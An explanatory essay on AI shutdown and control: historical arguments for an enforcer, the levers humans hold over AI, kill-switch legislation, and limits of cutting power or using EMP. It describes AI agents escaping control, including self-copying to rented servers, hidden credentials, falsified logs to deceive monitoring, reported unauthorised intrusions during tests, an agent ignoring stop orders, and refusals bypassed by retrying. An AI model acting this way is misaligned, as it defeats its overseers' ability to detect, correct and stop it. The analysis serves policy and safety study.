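# Whether humans can remain the enforcer above rival AI systems

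## What would it mean for humans to be the enforcer above rival AI systems?

Some proposals for living safely with powerful AI rely on rivalry. Several AI systems, built by different developers or given different goals, compete and watch one another, while humans act as the enforcer, a party that can punish any competitor for breaking the rules and that no competitor can punish or remove. An AI system defects when it breaks the rules humans set for it, for example by seizing resources, attacking a rival or resisting correction. A sanction is any loss the enforcer imposes in return, from a cut in computing power to deletion. The arrangement matters most if some of the systems turn out to be misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers or users intend. Enforcement can work even on badly motivated systems, as long as they expect punishment.

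The idea is usually traced to James Madison's essay on the American constitution, *The Federalist 51* (1788). Madison asked how to stop the branches of a government from encroaching on one another, given that outside safeguards had proved inadequate. He answered that each branch needed a will of its own, and that its officers needed both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He acknowledged that this arrangement makes up for a shortage of virtue.

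David Brin, a novelist and a physicist by training, applied the argument to AI in a 2023 essay for WIRED, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He reasoned that human regulators will soon be too slow to follow what AI systems do, so only other AI systems will be able to catch them cheating. He therefore proposed that humans push the most capable systems to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered identity anchored in a specific piece of hardware, which Brin calls a Soul Kernel, and anyone dealing with the system could query that hardware to check who was responsible for an action. Systems that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would do business with a system that lacked a valid identity. Brin thinks this might keep working long after human regulators have fallen behind, because each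 system would be watched by others as capable as itself.

### Why a contest needs someone outside it

Brin's scheme already contains a party stronger than the AIs. Someone allocates memory and processing power, and someone owns the computer that houses an AI's Soul Kernel and can disavow that AI. Some court must also decide whether an accusation is true, but Brin declines to define courts or police for such beings.

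His models are five arenas in which competition has served humans well: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. In most of them, someone other than the winner enforces the result. When a company wins a lawsuit, officers of the court, backed by the police, can collect the money from the loser. Traders can deal with strangers because a judge will uphold the contract. Science fits least well because it has no police, but journals and funders can still shut out researchers who commit fraud.

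A reader of Brin's blog warned that competition among AI systems could become an arms race, and added that "competitive games need rules and referees". Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, agreed "at all levels". Three years later, Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that every competitive system quickly dissolves without some entity to create regulations. But instead of human referees, he now considers an AI one, asking whether the AI systems will themselves decide to create a light-handed "overmind" to supervise their competition. That would solve the problem of human referees being too slow, but it would leave AI systems supervising themselves, which offers little reassurance to humans who want to remain the enforcer.

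Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) makes the classic case for a party outside the contest. People may all see that peace would benefit them and still fight, because nobody can rely on a promise that no one enforces. Covenants "without the sword", Hobbes writes, "are but words". He proposes that everyone confer their strength on one man or one assembly, which then has enough force to keep them all in awe.

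Hobbes gives no fixed amount of force that guarantees security. The amount needed depends on the enemy, and it is enough when the enemy's odds do not look good enough to tempt him to attack. He adds that when numbers are small, a small addition to one side decides the outcome. A world with a handful of leading AI systems fits this description, so a single jump in capability could upset its balance. Hobbes also warns that a large number of defenders does not help if each follows a private judgement, because they get in one another's way and a few who agree can subdue them. This applies to quarrelling human governments at least as much as to machines.

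The analogy with Hobbes's sovereign is weak in two ways. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that Hobbes assumes people are similar enough in body and mind that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the rest. Nobody can promise that this will be true of humans and future AI systems. Second, Hobbes's sovereign by agreement is strong because its subjects lend it their strength, whereas humans hold power over AI systems because they own the machines. This is closer to what Hobbes calls sovereignty by acquisition, in which a conqueror spares the defeated in return for obedience, or a father commands his children because he could destroy them if they refused. Such authority lasts only as long as the force behind it. In a later chapter, Hobbes warns that people who see no other reason to obey regard punishment as an act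 of hostility and resist it once they think they are strong enough.

Both writers also offer some hope. Madison observes that under anarchy even the stronger individuals accept a government, because they are unsure how long their advantage will last. Rival AI systems that fear one another might have the same reason to accept a human enforcer, provided it protected them. For Hobbes, the duty to obey ends when protection does. The reason to accept an enforcer disappears once one system, or a coalition, expects to win outright.

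### Who checks the enforcer

Madison disagrees with Hobbes about the enforcer, and his constitution places no one outside the system. The government must be able to control the governed and must then control itself. Its main restraint is its dependence on the people, with rivalry among the branches as an extra precaution. Madison also considered a power independent of society that would protect the weak from the strong. He called it "a precarious security", because it might side with the oppressor or turn on both parties. A single company or agency able to switch off every AI system in the world would be such a power.

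Hobbes thought the search for a check on the sovereign was hopeless, because anyone who can judge and punish the sovereign is a new sovereign who needs a judge in turn, and so on without end. Madison avoids this regress by having each branch of government restrain the others and voters restrain them all. A human enforcer can be restrained in the same way. Even if no AI system can remove the human enforcer, courts, legislatures and rival agencies can still remove the particular person who holds that role. These checks cause delay and require more people to agree before anyone acts.

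Concentrating the power creates its own risks. Madison doubted the value of giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature, because the holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Whoever holds a universal off switch for AI systems could fail in the same two ways.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a design in Madison's spirit. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and enterprises. A system counts as an actor, whether or not it is conscious or a legal person, when others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. For example, a bank may freeze an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it. The paper sorts power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (control of data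 and of what passes for fact), narrative, authoritative and physical. It then examines how each actor can restrain the others. The state can use legislation, bans, export controls, nationalisation and kill switches against AI. Enterprises own the systems and can limit what they do, and ordinary people can refuse to adopt them.

Two layers of institutions would keep these powers in balance. The distributed layer includes local vetoes over AI deployment, competing paths of AI development, human override in high-stakes settings, and expiry dates on any authority given to an AI system. The central layer includes oversight bodies that can demand evidence and impose sanctions, and a list of decisions AI may not make, such as criminal sentencing.

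Those central bodies act as the enforcer. Rivalry between machines, on which Brin relies almost entirely, plays a much smaller part: the paper's table of checks has no entry for AI against AI. The table also gives examples of checks without measuring their strength. The paper observes that removing an AI system becomes highly disruptive once an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around it, which counts against the kill switch. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see another danger in that AI has no legitimacy of its own and gets its authority from the humans who delegate to it. This authority can spread fast, but a single conspicuous failure can destroy trust in it, and the system cannot rebuild that trust itself. Humans can in principle withdraw the authority, but a system that could keep itself running would not need it.

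### The four levers

In place of Hobbes's sword, humans hold four levers over AI systems.

Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems. Chip makers choose their buyers, cloud companies choose their customers, and governments can restrict both. With less compute, a system runs more slowly or in fewer copies, and its developer needs longer to train a successor. Providers can apply this kind of pressure gradually. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI models already in use, describes increasingly severe measures, from limiting the rate of access to suspending a customer, retiring a model version and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the whole platform.

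Shutdown means stopping a running system. The company that hosts the model normally controls shutdown, though a government may be able to order it, within legal limits that vary. An AI agent consists of a model and a surrounding program that carries the model's instructions to other software. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes six places where someone could interrupt such an agent. If the provider halts the model's output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the provider cuts off the model's servers, the surrounding program keeps running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a related measure to be written into contracts, revoking an agent's credentials together with those of every sub-agent down the chain of delegation. Revocation does not wholly depend on the agent's cooperation, and the agent's principal can narrow its permissions instead.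 However, revocation works only where other parties check credentials before they deal with the agent.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. The developer of a closed model can lock the weights away, alter them by further training or delete them. Deleting every copy ends the model, but after a shutdown the developer could load the same weights and run it again. *The Law of Stop* notes that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require the preservation of weights and activity records after an ordered stop. This would protect the evidence but also make the sanction reversible. The developer of an open-weight model has given up this control, because anyone can download the weights.

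Physical infrastructure covers electricity, cooling, network cables, buildings and the factories that make chips and robots. Utilities, network operators and property owners control it day to day, with police and armed forces in reserve. Cutting the power to a data centre stops an AI system running there whatever its software does, but it also stops every other system in the building, including any that hospitals or banks rely on.

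An AI system can run only where its weights, chips and electricity are all available. To stop it, humans need to deny it just one of the three, but they must do so everywhere the other two are available, because the system can run in any place they miss.

### Six conditions of enforcement

An enforcer needs more than a means of intervening. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) borrows from cybernetics the idea that control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and that whoever runs the loop needs enough force, reaction time and reach to deal with whatever gets in the way. An enforcer facing an opponent that may hide and retaliate must meet six requirements: detect a defection, attribute it to the right system, reach the offender, hurt it enough, be willing to act, and survive retaliation.

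A sanction fails if any one of these six conditions fails. As an illustration, if each condition held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 53 percent of the time. In practice, failures would probably occur together, since a system good at hiding its conduct may also be good at hiding copies of itself.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system that handles purchasing for a shipping company diverts small payments and uses the money to rent servers, where it runs an unauthorised copy of itself.

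Somebody first has to notice the problem early. Small discrepancies in a ledger look like clerical errors, and each week they go unnoticed gives the copy more time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the familiar argument for an off switch assumes that humans identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

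The money could have been taken by the purchasing system, an employee or a competitor's AI system that broke in, and the loss alone doesn't show which. If the enforcer punishes the wrong party, the others learn that good conduct won't protect them, and rivals have a reason to frame one another. Brin's hardware identity addresses this problem, at least for systems that register.

If the offender is the original, the company can easily reach it, because it runs in the company's own cloud account. The copy may be running on rented machines abroad, under a false name, where the company has no means of reaching it.

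Whether a punishment deters an AI system depends on the system's goals and what it stands to lose. If a copy survives and pursues the same goal, the system may lose almost nothing when the original is deleted.

The company must also be willing to act, and Madison's worry about firmness applies here too. The company's ships might be unable to sail without the purchasing system, so a manager weighing a certain loss now against an uncertain danger later has a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

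Finally, the enforcer must be able to withstand the AI system's response. By now the system may hold the company's passwords or be able to stop its port equipment. If it can do enough damage to make the company back down, the company is just another contestant, with no enforcer above them all.

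## Which AI systems can authorities shut down today, and how quickly?

An authority can most easily stop a closed model that runs only on its developer's own servers, because one order to one company is enough. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export directive that forced the AI developer Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Hendrix's *The Debate Over xAI's Expansion in Memphis, Two Years In* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, attributes the order to the models' hacking ability and calls the result a shutdown. The episode is good evidence that a government can take a closed model away from its customers. But Anthropic still controlled both models and could carry out the order, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer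 had lost control.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US officials could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. Their case was favourable in one respect, because they assumed a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They also assumed that the system could not quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, although they say some agents seem able to do this. They set aside civilisational emergencies, in which people might disregard the legal obstacles.

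The paper identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and several uncertainties about which laws and institutions apply. If private firms do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with cutting power from the grid as a weak fallback.

### From monitoring to the power grid

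Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six levels. Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

The most basic level of control is detection and monitoring, which is the job of the developer and the deployer, the company that puts the model to use. It fails if the system hides its activity or if no human is watching carefully enough. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while the company was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, though this doesn't establish when OpenAI noticed it. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside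 companies, according to an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. An outside vendor had given the models internet access that they should not have had. Nobody knew about these intrusions at the time, so a kill switch could not have been used to stop them.

Once someone has noticed a problem, the developer or the cloud provider can disconnect the agent from the network or revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. Revoking credentials fails if the agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used some without their operators' knowledge.

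Cutting off an agent's access has a large advantage over telling it to stop, because it can work even when the agent ignores instructions. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent begin deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she had to shut it down. That worked because she knew which agent was responsible and could reach it.

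A developer can shut down its model, but this does not stop copies already running on infrastructure it does not control. It may not even stop an agent that depends on the developer's servers, because the program that runs the agent, called a harness, can send its requests to a different model. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* (2026), Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says that if OpenAI cuts him off, he can switch to Anthropic, then to a model hosted by Amazon or Google, and then to a Chinese one. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit on several computers at once, so Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be sure to stop an agent.

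Nguyen is right that an order to one developer stops only that developer's model, but his conclusion is too strong as practical advice. A harness needs an account or a stolen key to use anyone else's model, and providers that warned one another could refuse its requests. Stopping the agent would require several competing companies to recognise the same customer and act at about the same time. Even that would not be enough if the harness could fall back on an open-weight model running on its own machine.

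The fourth rung is the data centre, whose operator can switch off the machines regardless of who built the software. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in the same news report that a shutdown at the level of one building "could be trivially easy". The physical act is easy, but Colgan and colleagues are concerned that the person who has to perform it may be unwilling, impossible to reach, or compromised. A court can order an unwilling operator to act, but getting the order takes time.

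If the operator does nothing, authorities could try to cut the building off from the internet. They would need help from the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the colocation operator, which rents space and power for other companies' servers. They would have to close every connection, because the agent could continue through any they missed. The available legal powers are poorly suited to this, untested, or both. If isolation worked, though, it would leave the machines and their records intact, and the system could do little harm outside the building.

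The last resort is to disconnect the site from the electricity grid, which requires a utility, a grid operator or the government. This fails if the agent can use computers outside US jurisdiction. It also fails for at least a while because data centres are built to keep running when they lose grid power.

### Why cutting the grid connection may not cut the power

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup generators at once, according to Quartz. Energy Central's *The other downside of massive data centers*, quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in February 2025 about 40 data centres in the state, which had been using enough electricity for more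 than a million homes, moved to backup power simultaneously.

Nobody was trying to stop an AI system in either case. The data centres switched to backup power automatically, as their owners intended, and the same equipment would do the same after a deliberate disconnection. Generators run until their fuel is gone, and an operator can order more. To cut the power for good, someone would have to block fuel deliveries or enter the building and disable the generators. Either step requires the operator's cooperation or a police operation, and it would then be simpler to switch off the servers.

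The Virginia events also exposed a danger to other electricity users. A grid must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, so suddenly losing 1,500 megawatts of demand is a serious disturbance. Quartz reports that the grid operator and the local utility had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts in 2024. Disconnecting one building would be a much smaller shock, but an official who did not know which building held the agent could cause the same problem by disconnecting a whole cluster.

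Some data centres hardly need the grid. Hendrix mentions a growing number of gas turbines at the Memphis-area data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Where on-site turbines supply the electricity, the utility can't cut the power, so authorities would have to cut off the gas or disable the turbines.

### An agent on leased servers

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scenario that involves no superintelligence. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model for private use and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but the original developer cannot shut the agent down because it has no control over the agent or the hardware.

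Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than defenders do. Meanwhile, it sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring detects no problem.

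By this point three of the six responses have failed. The colocation operator is probably the best hope, because it could still switch off the machines. But its customer pays the bills and has records that look clean, while the accusation comes from strangers. If the operator acts on a mistaken accusation, it could be sued for breach of contract, so it may well prefer to wait for a judge. Someone then has to trace the intrusions to this building, gather evidence from the victims and persuade a court while the agent continues to work.

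Each part of the scenario is plausible. Firms license and fine-tune models, colocation is an ordinary business, and agents have already obtained credentials that their operators did not know about. The falsified logs are the most demanding assumption, since the agent has to deceive its own deployer for weeks without a mistake. The scenario would still be serious if the logs were accurate, because a careless firm might overlook them for just as long.

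Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might be left with only their last option. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. All four are very unlikely to occur together by chance, but a capable system could deliberately cause them by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by compromising the computers that would carry it out.

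A shutdown succeeds only if authorities can notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the agent establishes itself somewhere else. A better switch speeds up only the last of these steps. In the leased-server scenario, that step might take a few minutes, while noticing the problem might take weeks and a court decision perhaps days. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could host an agent are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the ones that could have produced it.

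### What the law allowed in late 2026

No US law required developers to keep a working means of intervening in their most powerful models when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to Lieu's office. Congress had not passed such a requirement by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended on 3 January.

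The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a permanent duty and an emergency power. The duty would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment, so even if the bill passed in December, it might not bind anyone until March 2027. When writing them, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that rely on it to an earlier version.

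The emergency power would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Homeland Security secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes cases where the system sabotages a shutdown instruction, conceals a capability or an action from monitoring, or pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt, provided the order was proportionate.

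The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had, and officials would then check. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would remain in force during the review. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

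On paper this is much faster than persuading a judge first, but the surrounding provisions weaken it. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time for officials to wait for information in an emergency. The bill also excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Under a literal reading, a developer whose shutdown mechanism broke when the government needed it might have committed no violation if it fixed the mechanism within that period. The bill does not explicitly require developers to rehearse a shutdown.

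The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That would hurt a company near the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year. A company that took in $100 million a day from its models ($36.5 billion a year) could pay the fine and keep running. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry such a company more.

The bill's coverage is also narrow. A system counts only if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and the company must also offer the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would almost certainly fall below these thresholds. The developer that licensed the model would probably meet them, but would not operate the agent. A broad rule might make developers build a remote stop into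 the copies they license, though the bill does not say so. The bill places no duty on data centre operators, network companies or utilities. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. That is somewhat unfair given the audits and technical duties in this bill, but it is accurate about everyone except the developer.

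Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, yet it may not cover that incident. As Broadband Breakfast points out, a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agent was inside another company's computers, but the point about the unreleased model is harder to answer.

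The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill from July, might fill this gap. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because this power covers development, it could apply to a model that is still in testing. The bill's sponsors had not settled how far it should override state law. In November one of them, Lori Trahan, circulated a revised outline but no revised text.

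In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require developers of advanced systems to install a kill switch and leave the companies in charge of using it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in Lieu's bill would largely resolve that concern, since a hospital's own software would not qualify. However, the prescription software may run on a large model that someone else is ordered to shut down.

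The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for finding the AI agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reports that Gottheimer compares this to a driver's licence for every agent. The institute cannot order a shutdown. But in the leased-server scenario, most of the time passed before anyone noticed the agent, and hospitals and utilities that followed such standards might have noticed it in their systems weeks earlier.

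California has no shutdown power yet. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that set up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Nearly two years earlier, he vetoed a state bill that would have required kill switches.

The Trump administration's position has been harder to interpret. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government early access to their models, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government acted against the two Anthropic models. In September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". These positions are compatible if the administration wants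 to be able to intervene without binding itself to a procedure. Alex Stamos, an executive at an AI security company, called the directive "vibes-based regulation", telling Hendrix that it had come with no written standard, no warning and no procedure for getting the model back.

An enforcer that improvises may act quickly, but companies and AI systems cannot adjust their behaviour to an unwritten rule. Improvised decisions also depend on the officials in office. Another administration, or the same one in a different month, could do nothing about the same model.

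### Controls built into chips

Another approach would build the shutdown mechanism into the processor. A chip could, for example, require a fresh, cryptographically signed permit at regular intervals, and slow down or stop if none arrived. Authorities would then stop issuing permits for the chips involved, without needing to find the building, persuade its operator or disable its generators.

Chips that need a signed permit to run would address several weaknesses of the other methods. But whoever issued the permits would have to know which chips a rogue agent was using, or else withhold permits from many innocent users. The chips would also have to stop their owners, or an AI system, from removing the permit check. Chips already in data centres would keep working without the check unless their manufacturers could add it through an update. And anyone who controlled or stole the signing key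 could shut down chips used by hospitals and banks as easily as those used by a rogue agent.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not require controls inside chips. Its duties fall on companies that operate AI systems, not on companies that only make chips. A developer could satisfy the bill entirely with software on its own servers. Such software is quick and precise, but it works only when the developer controls the machines. A control inside the chip would be most useful when the developer does not control them.

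### Is a shutdown duty worth having?

Supporters of a legal duty say that nobody should have to improvise during an emergency. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the press release from Lieu's office that brakes let cars go fast, and that developers able to stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. The release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is not strong evidence of what voters would accept in practice, because an advocacy group ran the poll and the proposal has few visible drawbacks. A better argument is that a developer that has spent years adding customers, copies and dependent services without planning for a shutdown may be unable to carry one out when it is needed.

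A clear law could also make officials and companies more willing to act. A data centre manager who receives a valid order no longer has to decide whether a suspicion justifies breaking a contract. An official with defined triggers and a review process may hesitate less than one who has to stretch export law. Both effects could help with the problem of disagreement that Colgan and colleagues describe, in which everyone waits for someone else to say that control has been lost.

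In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier doubts that the proposals are clear enough to have this effect, because it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act does name an official and list the triggers, but its threshold is vaguer. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe an attack on a power station or an agent that pads out its answers to please its users. The Act requires proportionality, which leaves whoever is in office to judge the difference.

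Other critics think the phrase "kill switch" misleads people. The Indian Express reports that most experts consider such switches impractical, but does not say how it established this. Its reasons are sound enough: AI services run in many data centres around the world, with backup systems, and stopping a model abruptly could disrupt the power grids and financial systems connected to it. People who believe that a single button can shut down AI may also see less need for monitoring, secure weights and careful testing.

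Supporters and critics of a shutdown switch are mostly talking about different systems. A switch is practical for a closed model on its developer's servers, and the Anthropic directive came close to using one. Most of the practical objections concern agents that have spread or that run on someone else's machines. These objections are good reasons to extend the duty to licensed copies and data centre operators, and to make companies practise, but they do little to justify letting the largest developers go without a reliable way to stop the systems they control.

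*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the worst incidents into those in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. Emergency orders can help with the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends spending money in advance on resilience, so that an AI system nobody can switch off has fewer things it can attack.

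## What can humans do about AI systems running on hardware they do not control?

A shutdown order works only if it reaches someone who controls the machine and is willing to obey. A copy of an AI system may be running on a hacked server, in a country that ignores the order, or on a computer whose owner wants it there. In those cases, humans have to find the copy, then isolate it, attack it, or cut off what it needs. The difficulty depends partly on how many places could be hosting it.

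### More places can run a model than could have built it

Developers train a model by feeding it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting its weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, while generating a token takes about two. Training on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating 90 trillion, which would take a single copy producing 100 tokens a second more than 28,000 years. Developers want to finish training in months, so they connect thousands of chips in large, conspicuous sites. Running the finished model requires only enough chips to hold its weights in memory and produce answers at a useful speed.

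The best open-weight models still need a lot of memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. It contains 896 "expert" networks and uses only 16 of them on any given request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. That reduces the arithmetic, but the computer must still store all the experts. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and require at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, which covers a study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla observes that most people who have such a model cannot run it.

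Smaller models can run in many more places but are less capable. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. An escaped system running a top model would need expensive machines, whose owners may notice the unauthorized use. A weaker system could hide on far more computers, and in a year models of that size may be as capable as today's best.

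### Losing control of the weights

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how the model is used, ban customers, repair its safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone can then remove the safeguards and pass copies on. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but this may offer little protection. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

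Theft also puts a copy of a model beyond its developer's control. The stolen copy will still run even if the developer changes every password and deletes its own files. A thief may keep the weights private, so fewer people have them than after a public release. But a thief can take the newest model, whereas open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones. An AI system could also escape its developer's control if it managed to copy its own weights to an outside server.

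*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest systems in existence.

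The gap in hacking ability is wider. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, using GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap has widened since. The gap may soon widen. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter US rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies and stronger American defences against rivals who train on the outputs of American models.

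Even nine months is a short time for a restriction to last. Less than five months after the June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher by Raschka's figures. The directive concerned hacking, where open models trail further, so this doesn't prove that Kimi had matched Fable 5's hacking ability. But it suggests that restricting a closed model mainly delays the spread of its abilities. AISI hopes defenders will use the delay to strengthen their systems with the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

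### Electromagnetic pulse

A rogue AI is one acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. If copies of one had already spread around the world, a government might want a weapon that reached all of them at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses with potentially global reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an extreme case, in which the AI poses an imminent catastrophic threat and may be able to survive without human maintainers.

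The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The military would detonate nuclear warheads in space, and the pulse would induce high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Bigger warheads would add little, because the strength of the pulse levels off as yield increases.

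Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may have particularly good shielding. Long power lines are more exposed, so a pulse might black out a region while the chips inside its data centres survived. Data centres with working generators could then keep running, though nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

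Covering enough ground would also be difficult, because each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land about 150. The atmosphere would need an unknown amount of time to recover between detonations.

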